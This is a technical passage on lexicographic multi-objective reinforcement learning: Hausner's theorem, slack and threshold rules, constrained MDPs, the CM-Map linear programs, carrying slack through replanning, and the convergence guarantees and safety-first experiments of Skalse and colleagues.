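*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the theorem for finite lists. Nakamura points out that Hausner's axioms yield an infinite list in general, and *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* treats the finite case separately. A finite list is always enough when there are finitely many possible outcomes.

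The preferences don't fully determine the utilities, because a designer can rescale each one, or add any multiple of a higher-priority utility to a lower-priority one, without changing the ranking. Adding five times the first value to the second turns a into (10, 51) and b into (9.2, 48), but a still ranks higher because its first value is larger.

### From single choices to sequences

Hausner's theorem treats each outcome as a whole. Shakerinava and colleagues extend it to agents that experience a sequence of events by adding a condition called memorylessness, adapted from an axiom in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022). Under this condition, an event must either leave every preference between possible futures unchanged or make all futures equally good. Events that make all futures equally good act as endings. After any other event, the agent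 can forget the past and rank only what is still to come.

With this condition added, the utility of an event e followed by a future τ must have the form

u(e, then τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) · u(τ).

Here r(e) is a vector of rewards, one per priority level, and Γ(e) is a matrix that replaces the discount factor. Unless e is an ending, the matrix has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it, so the future value of a lower objective never affects a higher one. Entries below the diagonal can let the future value of a higher objective affect a lower one. Most earlier work, including that of Skalse and colleagues, assumes these entries are zero, which leaves a separate discount factor for each objective. A stronger condition on how delay affects preferences reduces the matrix to a single fixed γ.

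The theorem therefore derives the vector rewards of lexicographic reinforcement learning from conditions on preferences. A fixed threshold on the total return violates memorylessness, because an earlier loss can change which of a and b is better.

### When safety comes first

Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many utilities an agent needs, but Shakerinava and colleagues identify a simple case that needs exactly two. Suppose one outcome is a disaster, a lottery with any chance of disaster is worse than every lottery without one, and preferences among the safe lotteries meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The agent then compares the probability of safety first, and expected utility only when those probabilities are equal. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* proves an earlier theorem with a similar structure, in which continuity holds for some options but not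 for the rest.

In the two-dimensional version, a safe outcome has the utility (0, its ordinary utility) and a disaster has (−1, 0). The first entry of a lottery's average is then minus the probability of disaster. For a sequence that begins with a safe event worth r and continues with a future worth (u₁, u₂), the value is

(u₁, (1 + u₁) · r + γ · u₂).

The factor 1 + u₁ is the probability that the future is safe. Suppose the agent earns 5 now, then has a 10% chance of disaster and otherwise earns 20. Without discounting, the future is worth (−0.1, 18) and the whole sequence is worth (−0.1, 22.5). The 5 adds only 4.5 because a disaster would also erase the reward already earned.

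The paper illustrates this with a four-step task in which leaving certain states carries a 10% risk of disaster. In one state, the agent goes left because that route is safer, giving up a high reward on the right. In another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward.

This order has no tolerance, so a difference of one in a billion in the probability of disaster outweighs any difference in reward. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the designer will not trade one objective for another, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

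### Optimal policies with and without independence

Dropping continuity gives up surprisingly little. With one objective, there is a policy that always takes the same action in the same state and is optimal from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this also holds for lexicographic MDPs if every diagonal entry of Γ is below 1. A policy is optimal from every state exactly when it always takes actions with the lexicographically best Q-values.

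Their proof resembles lexicographic value iteration with zero slack. It keeps only the best actions for the first objective, so all the remaining policies have the same value on that objective. The second objective then becomes an ordinary single-objective problem, and the same process repeats for each later objective. With positive slack, the remaining policies can differ in value on the first objective, so the argument fails at its first step.

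This proof doesn't cover the safety-first case, whose diagonal contains a 1 because a disaster later is as bad as a disaster now. But for tasks of fixed length, *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) proves a result that needs no discounting. If preferences are complete and transitive and meet a one-way version of independence, some deterministic policy is optimal at every point the agent can reach, although it may need to depend on the past. The one-way version requires only that if q is at least as good as p, mixing both with the same third lottery never makes p better than q.

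Constrained MDPs lack these properties. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises one return while keeping others within stated bounds. *Constrained MDPs and the Reward Hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, gives an example with two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay or move right. On the right, it can only stay. The rewards are:

| Action | Reward to maximise | Reward that must average at least 0 |
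|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 0 | 0 |
| Move right | 1 | −1 |
| Stay on the right | 1 | 1 |

Only the immediate reward counts (γ = 0). Moving right breaks the constraint when the agent starts on the left, but starts on the right earn a surplus that can pay for it. The best policy that ignores history therefore depends on how often the agent starts on each side:

| Chance of starting on the left | Best probability of moving right from there |
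|---|---|
| 50% or less | 100% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 100% | 0% |

No single policy of this kind is best for every starting distribution. At 75%, the agent also has to randomise. If it must always act the same way on the left, it has to stay there, and it averages 0.25 instead of 0.5 on the reward it maximises.

A weighted sum can't reproduce this behaviour. The agent always moves right if the constrained reward's weight is below 1, and never does if it is above 1. At exactly 1 the two actions tie, so the agent has no reason to move right one time in three rather than at any other rate.

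Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the independence axiom, which lexicographic MDPs satisfy and constrained MDPs violate. In Szepesvári's example, the common third lottery is starting on the right, where the agent has no choice to make. The probability of starting there still changes what the agent should do when it starts on the left.

### The scaling argument

An agent with a tolerance accepts small losses on the first objective for some gain on the second, but refuses large losses whatever the gain. Suppose it ranks options by their average value vectors and will always accept a loss of 0.8 on the first objective for a gain of 1 on the second. If it must choose between (100, 0) and (20, 100), taking the second option means losing 80 on the first objective to gain 100 on the second.

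If (100, 0) and (20, 100) are each mixed with the same third lottery, which gets a probability of 99%, the difference between the two mixtures is only 1% of the original, a loss of 0.8 for a gain of 1. The agent accepts this trade, so it prefers the mixture that contains (20, 100). By independence, it must also prefer (20, 100) to (100, 0). The same argument works for a loss of 8,000 and a gain of 10,000, so the agent must accept any loss, however large, if the gain grows in proportion.

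Independence also rules out accepting the small trade only at some levels of the first objective, as a fixed threshold does. Suppose the agent prefers b to a. Let y be any other option, and let y′ be 0.8 lower than y on the first objective and 1 higher on the second. By independence, the agent still prefers b to a when each is mixed half and half with y. The mixture of b and y has the same average as the mixture of a and y′, so the agent prefers the mixture of a and y′ to the mixture of a and y. By independence again, it must prefer y′ to y, which means accepting the trade from y as well.

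Hausner's theorem leads to the same conclusion. If only average value vectors matter, the first utility in the list is a weighted sum of the objectives. If the second objective has zero weight in that sum, the agent accepts no loss on the first. If the weight is positive, a large enough gain on the second objective makes up for any loss on the first. The agent therefore can't accept small losses on the first objective and refuse large ones whatever the gain on the second.

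The running example shows both kinds of tolerance breaking independence. Each row mixes two actions half and half with (7, 0):

| Rule | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise slack, δ = 1 | a (10, 1) beats c (8.4, 3) | (8.5, 0.5) loses to (7.7, 1.5) |
| Fixed threshold, τ = 9 | b (9.2, 2) beats a (10, 1) | (8.1, 1) loses to (8.5, 0.5) |

Under the pairwise rule, mixing halves the gap between a and c from 1.6 to 0.8, which is within the slack, so the preference reverses. This happens even when the third option is a itself. The agent prefers a to c, but it prefers a coin toss between them, which averages (9.2, 2), to getting a for certain. The slack filter produces the same reversal because it agrees with the pairwise rule when there are only two options.

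Under the fixed threshold, mixing with (7, 0) pulls both averages below 9, where the first objective counts in full again. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) uses the opposite effect to show that constrained MDPs violate independence. In its example, a forbidden option becomes acceptable when mixed with one that satisfies the constraint by a wide enough margin.

One-way independence, the weaker condition used by Colaço Carr and colleagues, does not avoid the problem. If the agent prefers a to c, the condition rules out preferring the mixture with c to the mixture with a.

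### Applying the threshold to each run

The argument depends on the agent judging average returns. If the agent clips each run's return at τ before averaging, its preferences can still satisfy independence. With τ = 9, a and b both have a clipped first value of 9, so b wins on the second objective. After each is mixed evenly with (7, 0), both have an average clipped first value of 8, and b still wins. This rule compares two linear utilities lexicographically, so it is consistent with Hausner's theorem.

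This version tolerates guaranteed losses on the first objective but hardly any risk of missing the threshold. Suppose an option returns 9.2 on the first objective in 99.9% of runs and 8.9 in the rest, and always returns 1,000 on the second. Its clipped average is 8.9999, so it loses to option a, which always reaches 9 but scores only 1 on the second objective. Any chance of missing the threshold therefore brings back the rigidity of the strict order. Memorylessness also fails, so the agent must track its past rewards.

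The same change can't fix slack. Actions a, b and c have deterministic outcomes, so judging each run separately leaves the pairwise cycle and the filter's menu dependence unchanged.

### Evaluating whole policies

A designer might reply that an agent that evaluates whole policies need not satisfy independence. Such an agent chooses once, at the start, and the averages it compares already include every chance event. If a delivery company promises a certain yearly average, it makes sense to work harder on good days because bad days will pull the average down.

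*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this reply some support. It points out that a goal expressed as a reward function must obey a set of axioms that includes independence, and it says designers should ask whether this is always appropriate. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* studies a family of goals, including constrained MDPs, that depend on how often a policy visits each state and action. No reward function that stays the same over time can express them all.

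The reply is sound as a defence of ranking policies by a fixed threshold. That ranking is complete and transitive, and a designer who cares about the average over many runs has good reason to use it. But the agent must then stick to its plan. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent receives (7, 0) or gets to choose between a and b. With τ = 9, the best plan is to choose a, which averages (8.5, 0.5). But if the coin gives the agent the choice, b now ranks higher. If the agent re-evaluates and takes b, it averages (8.1, 1), which ranks below the original plan when judged from the start.

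Colaço Carr and colleagues show how general this problem is with an example. Their agent can take an action that is good if a particular opening is sure to have occurred, and bad otherwise. At the start no opening is certain, so the best plan always avoids the action. After that opening, taking the action is better. The preferences are complete and transitive, yet no policy is optimal both at the start and after that opening.

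Evaluating whole policies therefore gives up the property that lets the Bellman equation build a good plan from good continuations. It also doesn't prevent cycles under the pairwise slack rule, which can arise among three policies as easily as among three actions.

### The rules side by side

The table assumes that the agent knows every value exactly. The rules compare average returns, except in the last row.

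| Rule | Transitive? | Independent? | Menu-dependent? | Tolerance on the first objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict lexicographic order | yes | yes | no | none |
| Weighted sum | yes | yes | no | no limit: any loss is acceptable for a large enough gain |
| Pairwise slack | no | no | yes, if a program must choose from a cycle | up to δ in each comparison |
| Slack filter | not when applied to pairs | no | yes | up to δ below the best available |
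| Fixed threshold | yes | no | no | any loss that keeps the average at τ or above |
| Fixed threshold on each run | yes | yes | no | any loss that keeps every run at τ or above |

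## Fixing the reference values for whole policies

A fixed threshold ranks policies consistently, but the designer has to know roughly what the agent can achieve before setting it. Slack doesn't require that knowledge because it is measured from the best available value. One repair combines the two by computing the best value that any policy can reach from the start state, subtracting the slack once, and using the result as a threshold for complete policies.

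### A chain of constrained problems

Miura and colleagues define the optimal policy one objective at a time. With their costs turned into values, and s₀ as the start state, the definition reads:

- V₁\* is the highest first value that any policy reaches from s₀.
- V₂\* is the highest second value among policies whose first value from s₀ is at least V₁\* − δ₁.
- V₃\* is the highest third value among policies that meet that limit and whose second value from s₀ is at least V₂\* − δ₂.

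The pattern continues down the list, and a policy that reaches the last of these values is optimal. Each value is an expected return over a complete run, so δ₁ limits the average total loss. That loss may come from one large sacrifice or many small ones, which the local slack of Wray and colleagues does not allow.

The second reference value must be the best value among policies that meet the first limit. Suppose the running example had a third objective, and the designer allowed a slack of 0.5 on the second objective, measured from the best value of any action, which is 3 for action c. The agent would then need at least 2.5 on the second objective and at least 9 on the first, and no action or mixture of actions achieves both.

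Preference cycles disappear because V₁\* − δ₁ stays the same throughout the comparison. In the running example it is 10 − 1 = 9, so the ranking is the same as with a fixed threshold of 9, with b first, then a, then c. A long chain of options, each slightly worse on the first objective, can't lead the agent below 9 on that objective. With more objectives, each one except the last gets its own threshold τᵢ = Vᵢ\* − δᵢ. Clipping values at these thresholds and comparing them lexicographically gives a weak order with the optimal policy at the top.

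*Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) also measures slack from the optimal value of a higher-priority objective, but lets the designer arrange the objectives in a graph instead of a single list. Its example is a robot that travels to a goal, monitors one room and avoids another, with priorities and tolerances that vary by customer.

### Linear programming over expected visits

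CM-Map, an algorithm by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, follows this definition step by step. It first maximises the first objective without constraints. It then sets V₁\* − δ₁ as a lower bound on the first objective and maximises the second, sets V₂\* − δ₂ as a lower bound on the second and maximises the third, and so on. A task with k objectives therefore requires solving k problems, all but the first of which are constrained MDPs.

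CM-Map can solve each problem as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of variables under linear equations and inequalities. The variables are expected visits. For each state s and action x, n(s, x) is the expected number of times the policy takes x in s before the episode ends. A policy's total return on an objective is then the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the expected reward for that action. The counts describe a possible policy if they meet four conditions:

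- No count is negative.
- The agent leaves the start state once more than it enters it.
- It leaves every other state, apart from the goals, exactly as often as it enters it.
- It enters a goal exactly once.

Each higher objective j adds one inequality that keeps the objective's total at Vⱼ\* − δⱼ or above. To recover the policy, the algorithm divides each n(s, x) by the total count for all actions in s, which gives the probability of taking x in s.

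In the earlier task, the agent can stop and receive (8.6, 0), or lose 0.5 on the first objective to reach the state with a, b and c. The counts for stopping and continuing add up to 1, and the counts for a, b and c add up to the count for continuing. The first program finds V₁\* = 9.5, which the agent gets by continuing and taking a. With δ = 1, the second program maximises the second objective while keeping the first at 8.5 or more. One optimal policy always continues, then takes b 75% of the time and c 25% of the time, for an average of (8.5, 2.25). The loss of 0.5 is part of the same total as the later rewards, so it is always taken into account, unlike in thresholded lexicographic Q-learning.

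The result also changes gradually with the reference value. In this task, each unit of slack raises the second objective by 1.25 units until the agent always takes c. If the algorithm overestimated V₁\* by 0.01, the second value would fall by only 0.0125. Under the slack filter, the same error near a boundary could switch the agent to a different action.

Small numerical errors are unavoidable, even when the designer wants no slack. *Distributed Multi-Step Model Predictive Control for Consensus* (2026) chooses among control plans that are exactly optimal on a primary objective. It notes that programmers often allow a very small slack because solvers work with finite precision. Some of its theorems assume exact optimality and would then need rewording to cover nearly optimal plans.

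### Policies that toss a coin

The optimal policy in the last example chooses at random, as does the optimal policy in the two-route task from Miura and colleagues. In that task, the average loss on the first objective equals the probability of taking the second route, so a slack of 0.3 lets the agent take that route in 30% of runs. The agent then averages −0.7 on the second objective, while a deterministic policy must always take the first route and gets −1.

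In three runs out of ten, the agent loses 1 on the first objective, more than three times the slack. This definition is therefore unsuitable for a designer who needs every run to stay within 0.3 of the best.

The agent needs little randomness. The program has one equation for each state the agent visits and one inequality for each of the k − 1 higher objectives. By a standard result in linear programming, some optimal solution has no more positive counts than there are equations and inequalities. Every visited state has at least one positive count, which leaves at most k − 1 additional actions across the whole task. With two objectives, the agent has to randomize in at most one state.

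Ruling out randomness makes planning much harder. The proof by Pineda and colleagues that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard rests, according to Miura and colleagues, on a result that Feinberg published in 2000 for constrained MDPs. A simple case helps to explain the difficulty. Suppose the agent passes three optional detours on its way to the goal, with a total slack of 10:

| Detour | Loss on the first objective | Gain on the second objective |
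|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that may randomise can start with the detour that has the best ratio of gain to loss. It always takes detour 1 and uses the remaining 4 units of slack to take detour 2 in 80% of runs, for a gain of 11. A deterministic agent that starts with detour 1 doesn't have enough slack left for another and gains only 7. Its best choice is to skip detour 1 and take the other two, for a gain of 10. To find this, it has to compare combinations of detours, whose number doubles with each additional detour. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Miura and colleagues note that a deterministic policy can still be worth finding when people need to interpret it.

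### A solution always exists

Miura and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists and reaches a goal with certainty under two conditions. At least one policy must reach a goal with certainty from every state, and every policy that may fail to do so must incur an infinite loss on the first objective.

The proof adds one objective at a time. A policy that is optimal for the first k objectives reaches Vₖ\* exactly and stays within the slack on the higher-priority objectives, so it meets every limit in the next problem. That problem therefore has at least one candidate, and it has a best one because its objective is bounded. A policy that might never finish can't be the answer, since its infinite loss would break the first limit.

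The second condition applies only to the first objective, so a lower objective may be zero in most states, as a penalty for hitting objects usually is. The condition also prevents the delivery robot from waiting forever, as it did under local slack, because its delay would then be infinite.

The theorem does not cover the 3×3 maze, which discounts future rewards, but measuring slack over whole policies solves the maze too. A slack of 2 sets the limit at 7. The detour around the penalty meets this limit, but staying beside the goal forever does not.

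Constraints set by hand don't guarantee that a solution exists. If the fastest trip takes 40 minutes, no policy can satisfy a 30-minute constraint. Miura and colleagues therefore consider slack better when a task has no obvious budget, but accept that other tasks are easier to specify with constraints. Slack's guarantee of a solution can also be unwelcome. If even the safest policy is dangerous, slack on safety permits a slightly more dangerous one, whereas a fixed constraint would show that no acceptable policy exists.

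Tercan and Prabhu observe that the order of importance no longer matters once the agent can meet all the thresholds together, so constrained MDPs can also solve problems with fixed thresholds. Each test in their search for the thresholds the agent can meet requires solving one constrained MDP. With seven thresholds, a binary search needs only three tests.

If the agent can't meet every threshold, it should get as close as it can to the first one it misses while still meeting the more important ones. Lower objectives only break ties. CM-Map doesn't have to search for the first missed threshold, because each of its problems has a solution, but it has to solve them in order, since each limit depends on the previous answer.

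### Planning times

A plain linear program includes every action in every state, even states that no sensible policy would visit. Miura and colleagues avoid much of this computation with heuristic search. Their method starts with a small set of states around the start state and treats the states at its edge as temporary goals, with optimistic estimates of the values beyond them. It solves a linear program for this set, adds the successors of any edge states that the solution reaches, and repeats. If the estimates are never worse than the true values, the final policy is optimal. An improved version uses the search for the first objective to get better estimates for the lower ones.

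The researchers gave each method 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory. With a slack of 1 on each of the first two objectives, the planning times and the numbers of states generated were:

| Task | Full linear program | Heuristic search | Heuristic search with reused estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaceTrack, "blank" | 812.6 s; 74,636 states | 30.0 s; 4,401 states | 26.0 s; 3,429 states |
| RaceTrack, "sym" | 142.3 s; 61,862 states | 193.1 s; 8,830 states | 47.7 s; 3,803 states |
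| RaceTrack, "track1" | 84.7 s; 14,270 states | 187.0 s; 8,601 states | 81.1 s; 7,818 states |
| Engine planning, Amherst–Northampton | 195.4 s; 34,777 states | 82.7 s; 2,641 states | 67.6 s; 2,605 states |
| Engine planning, Northampton–Holyoke | 83.5 s; 34,945 states | 49.0 s; 2,279 states | 41.4 s; 2,241 states |

Heuristic search solves a new linear program every time it adds states, so it saves time only if it can ignore most of the state space. On "track1" it had to generate more than half of the states, and the version without reused estimates took over twice as long as the full linear program. Heuristic search had its largest advantage in SearchRescue. On five-by-five grids, the full program solved none of the instances, some of which had tens of millions of states. The search methods solved between 17 and 28 of the 30 instances in each setting and generated about 3,300 to 10,500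 states on average.

All these methods require the transition probabilities and rewards in advance, so the times are little help in predicting how long an agent would take if it had to learn them.

### New options move the reference

Menu dependence returns when the task changes. In the running example with random choices allowed, the agent averages (9, 2.25) when all three actions are available. Without a, the best first value is 9.2 and the limit drops to 8.2, so the agent always takes c and gets (8.4, 3).

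New options can also disqualify a policy that people have already approved. Suppose the fastest trip to the airport takes 25 minutes, the slack is 5 minutes, and the agent takes a quiet 29-minute route. If a new road cuts the fastest trip to 22 minutes, the limit falls from 30 minutes to 27, and the quiet route no longer qualifies, although it is as fast as before. The designer could prevent this by keeping the 30-minute limit, but that would turn the slack into a fixed threshold, which may become too loose or impossible to meet.

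Whole-policy slack also still violates independence, as Shakerinava and colleagues found for constrained MDPs in general.

### Replanning renews the slack

The limit on the total loss holds only if the agent follows its policy to the end. Many agents replan because their model is imperfect or the situation has changed. If the agent computes a new reference value from its current state each time it replans, it ignores what it has already given up and receives the full slack again.

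Suppose a task has five stages. At each stage, the agent can give up 1 on the first objective to gain 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1 on the second, in that order. With a slack of δ = 1, the best plan is to accept only the first trade, for a total of (−1, 5). But if the agent replans before every stage, the best value it can still get on the first objective is always 0, and it can again give up 1. It therefore accepts all five trades and ends with (−5, 15).

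Five rounds of planning can therefore lose up to 5. The loss may be smaller, depending on when each plan uses the slack. If the gains rose from 1 to 5 instead, every plan would use the slack in the last stage, and the total loss would be 1.

If the agent replans before every action, the bound on its total loss is again δ / (1 − γ), as with local slack, because a plan that loses at most δ in total can lose at most δ through its first action. The delivery robot can again wait forever. Waiting a minute before driving uses no extra energy, so a plan that starts with a wait is as good as one that doesn't, and the robot can make the same plan a minute later.

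How much this matters depends on whether losses accumulate. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) tested a continually replanning controller on a robot arm mounted on a moving base. The first task was to keep the end of the arm on a path, with a tolerance of 1 mm or 1 cm, and the second was to guide the base. The larger tolerance could improve the second task at the expense of the first, but the compromise was temporary and mainly made the arm's error more variable. The arm can return to its path after straying, so its errors need not accumulate as a traveller's lost minutes do.

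### Carrying the unspent slack forward

The agent can avoid these extra losses by tracking how much slack it has left. It starts with δ. After taking action x in state s, it subtracts V₁\*(s) − Q₁\*(s, x), the amount by which x falls short of the best first value available from s. It then divides the remainder by γ, because later losses are discounted, and uses the result as the slack for its next plan. In the five-stage task, the first trade uses up all the slack, so the agent refuses the other four however often it replans. If the agent chose its action at random, it should subtract the average shortfall of the actions it might have taken.

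Under this account, only the agent's own choices use up slack, while bad luck just lowers the best value still available. The closest published treatments deal with constrained problems, where the limit usually covers the effects of luck as well, which causes other difficulties.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example that Haviv published in 1996. An agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. Half the time, it ends up in a part of the task where it spends 20% of its time in bad states and has no choices to make. Otherwise, it chooses between earning $10 per step and earning $20 per step with 10% of its time in bad states. From the start, the $20 option would bring the average to 15%, so the agent has to plan for the $10 option. If it replans once it has avoided the first part, 10% is within the limit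 and it switches to the $20 option.

Chong and colleagues show that the original plan remains optimal if the agent replans with a "residual" limit. Here that limit is 5%, because the average of 20% and 5% is 12.5%. But the agent must then be more careful because of a misfortune it has already escaped.

The opposite happens in another of their examples, where a person who must not be broke more than 30% of the time has a small chance of winning the lottery. People who don't win and live carefully are broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1%, the overall rate stays below 30% however the winners behave, so the optimal policy is to squander the prize. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should apply only to the consequences of the agent's decisions.

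Carrying a budget forward can also work badly if the original plan didn't anticipate it. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that chooses between two tunnels and can't be sure which one is rocky. Its expected damage has to stay below 5. The optimal plan can send the rover into the more rewarding tunnel even after a sensor reading that implies an expected damage of 8, because that reading was unlikely at the outset and lower damage in other runs offsets the excess.

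In a simplified version of this task, the researchers compared three approaches:

| Approach | Average reward | Runs that break the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plan once, with a limit on the average from the start | 12.00 | 51% |
| Use the same method but replan with the remaining budget | 6.12 | 0% |
| Plan from the start to respect the remaining budget at every step | 10.00 | 0% |

The first plan opens with a move that is worthwhile only if the rover can go over the limit after bad news. When the rover replans, it no longer goes over the limit, so the opening move is wasted. Replanning lowered the reward in five of six test problems. It also reduced the share of runs that broke the limit in five of the six, but raised it from 51% to 78% in the other. The third approach never broke the limit, though it sometimes gave up a good deal of reward and its algorithm may not finish on every problem.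 An agent that will carry slack forward should therefore plan for this from the start.

One way to build this into the plan is to make the budget part of the state. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), the policy depends on the current budget and chooses the next budget along with each action. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and allows only actions that can't push the total over the budget, so no run exceeds it. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) uses a similar variable in tasks with uncertain transition probabilities. In all three, a form of the Bellman equation works again. However, the state space is larger, as in the toll-road example, and an agent with slack on several objectives would need a separate budget variable for each.

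A limit that must hold at every step also removes the benefit of tossing a coin. In the two-route example, the second route loses 1 on the first objective. If the slack of 0.3 still applies after the coin has landed, the agent can never take that route, and its value on the second objective falls from −0.7 to −1. Ho and colleagues prove that their version of the problem has a deterministic optimal policy whenever some policy meets the limits.

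## Learning methods: shrinking slack and projected gradients

Constrained planning needs the transition probabilities and rewards in advance. An agent that learns from experience has only estimates of them, which gives designers a second reason to allow slack. A designer may allow a loss of 1 because the loss is acceptable, or because the agent can't yet tell apart two values that differ by 1. Slack that expresses a preference should stay the same however much the agent learns, while slack that allows for estimation error should shrink as the estimates improve. Most of the learning methods with convergence proofs use slack only to allow for estimation error.

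### A slack smaller than every real difference

The value-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues applies the slack filter with the same local slack η on every objective, including the last. It keeps separate Q-values for each objective and repeats three steps:

1. Take a random action with a small probability that falls over time. Otherwise apply the filter to the current estimates and pick at random among the actions that remain.
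2. Observe the rewards and the next state.
3. For each objective, move the estimate towards the reward plus γ times the best value in the next state among the actions that higher objectives allow.

To see why η must be positive, suppose the running example had a fourth action, d = (10, 0), which ties with a on the first objective and is worse on the second. The strict order picks a. With η = 0, the agent picks whichever has the higher first estimate, so a tiny error can make it take d. With η = 0.4, it keeps both and takes a for its higher second value. The filter chooses correctly if all the errors are below 0.2, because a and d then appear less than 0.4 apart on the first objective, while b appears more than 0.4 behind the best.

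Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy is certain to end the episode.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly.
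- η is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the Q-values of two actions in the same state, on any objective.

Read literally, the last condition excludes exact ties, because a tie makes the smallest difference zero, and then no positive η can satisfy the condition. But without ties, the first objective would decide every choice. The condition makes sense if it covers only pairs with unequal values, as in the example with d.

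Under this condition, the filter eventually treats two values as equal only if they really are equal. This gives the strict lexicographic order, so preference cycles and menu dependence disappear. But the condition rules out the designer's slack of 1, because a and b differ by only 0.8.

The smallest difference can be very small, and the designer usually can't know it in advance. Suppose the first objective gives a reward of 1 at a goal 100 steps away and γ is 0.99. Arriving one step later lowers the Q-value from about 0.366 to 0.362, so η has to be below 0.004, and the estimates have to be at least as accurate.

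Skalse and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and add a guarantee for any positive η. In the limit, the policy falls at most η / (1 − γ) short of a strictly optimal one on each of the first two objectives. Wray and colleagues derived the same bound for the first objective in planning. The bound extends to the second objective because strictly optimal actions always pass the first filter. It doesn't extend to the third because an action that passes the first filter only because of the slack may have a second value so much better that the second filter removes the optimal action.

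### A slack that shrinks to zero

The same paper presents a second family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly. A policy can be a neural network whose parameters, written θ, determine the probability of each action. Policy-gradient methods estimate the direction in which changing θ raises the expected return fastest, change θ slightly in that direction, and repeat.

With two objectives, the algorithm first raises the return J₁ until it stops improving and records the value it has reached, k₁. It then maximises J₂ while keeping J₁ at k₁ − δ or above. To do so, it follows the gradient of

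J₂(θ) + μ · (J₁(θ) − k₁ + δ),

where μ ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm adjusts as it learns. When J₁ is below the limit, μ rises and the first objective counts for more. When J₁ is above the limit, μ falls. Each further objective adds a constraint with its own multiplier.

At any moment the agent therefore optimises a weighted sum, but the weights change until the constraints hold. In the running example, the agent moves towards c when μ is below 1.25 and towards a when it is above. With δ = 1, it can settle on a mixture with value (9, 2.25), which is not the unique optimum for any fixed weight.

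Skalse and colleagues start with a small positive slack δ, rather than keeping it at 1, and shrink it to zero. It starts positive because the Lagrangian method requires some policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare. With δ = 0, the only policy that reaches 10 on the first objective is always taking a, which leaves no room. At δ = 0.1 the best mixture is worth (9.9, 1.125), and as δ goes to zero the agent returns to (10, 1).

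The algorithm updates all the objectives at once, with learning rates that shrink at different speeds. Each objective is updated so much faster than the next that it can be treated as settled while the next is learned. The slack shrinks faster than the slowest of these learning rates.

If the single-objective method inside the algorithm converges to a local or global optimum, up to some error, the lexicographic version does the same for the ranked objectives. The paper applies this result to two standard methods, A2C and PPO. The A2C version converges to a local optimum. Under stronger assumptions, the PPO version converges to a global optimum, with an error that approaches zero as its two-layer networks grow wider.

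### Tests with many objectives and with safety constraints

To see how learning time grows with the number of objectives, Skalse and colleagues generated random tasks with 256 or 512 states, four actions and up to 16 rewards, using 30 tasks for each setting. Learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards. This is encouraging, but if the random rewards rarely tied, the first objective almost entirely determined the policy.

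A second set of tests put safety first and performance second. The researchers ran three lexicographic learners, LDQN, LA2C and LPPO, ten times in each environment. LDQN is the value-based algorithm with a neural network, and the other two use policy gradients. The researchers compared all three with RCPO, AproPO and VaR_AC, which are methods for constrained problems.

| Environment | Safety | Performance |
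|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart that should stay in a safe region | all but VaR_AC learned quite safe policies | LDQN earned the most of the safer methods, LA2C and LPPO the least |
| Crossing a grid with unsafe squares, where 10% of moves go in a random direction | LDQN was safest; LA2C, LPPO, RCPO and VaR_AC were similar to one another | LA2C and LPPO earned the most; LDQN earned nothing |
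| Driving through a busy intersection | every method caused about as many collisions as random driving | LA2C and RCPO earned the most of the methods with a safety objective |

The grid result may show how rigid a strict order is. If every route to the goal risks a random push into an unsafe square, an agent that puts safety first should stay away from the goal, as LDQN did. A designer who wanted the agent to reach the goal would need a real tolerance on safety, which this algorithm's guarantee excludes.

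At the intersection, the agents failed to learn the first objective and improved on the second instead, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. A designer might disagree, since a car that can't avoid collisions probably shouldn't get better at reaching its destination. The training may also have been too short, at about 20,000 interactions compared with four million on the grid. The promise of safety applies only to the final policy, and the algorithms allow unsafe behaviour during training.

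### A missing preference

Tercan and Prabhu object that this approach avoids the problems of tolerance by not allowing any. The value-based version needs a slack too small to permit a real trade-off between objectives, and the policy-based version can't treat all values above a threshold as equal. Neither algorithm can represent the preference of a traveller who is happy with any trip under 30 minutes.

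The objection is correct about the guarantees, but the algorithms are more flexible. The value-based algorithm still runs with η = 1. In the running example, it then drops c and picks between a and b at random, because their second values are also within the slack of each other. Without slack on the last objective, it would choose b. Either way, it is an ordinary slack filter again, so its choices depend on the menu and its losses add up over time.

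The policy-based algorithm is more promising. If the designer held δ at 1 instead of shrinking it, the constraint would limit the average loss of a whole policy, as constrained planning does. The algorithm records k₁ once the first objective has converged and doesn't lower it afterwards, so it wouldn't grant new slack with every update. But the convergence proof assumes a vanishing slack, and k₁ depends on the optimum the agent has found. If learning gets stuck at a value of 9.5 for the first objective, a slack of 1 allows that value to fall to 8.5.

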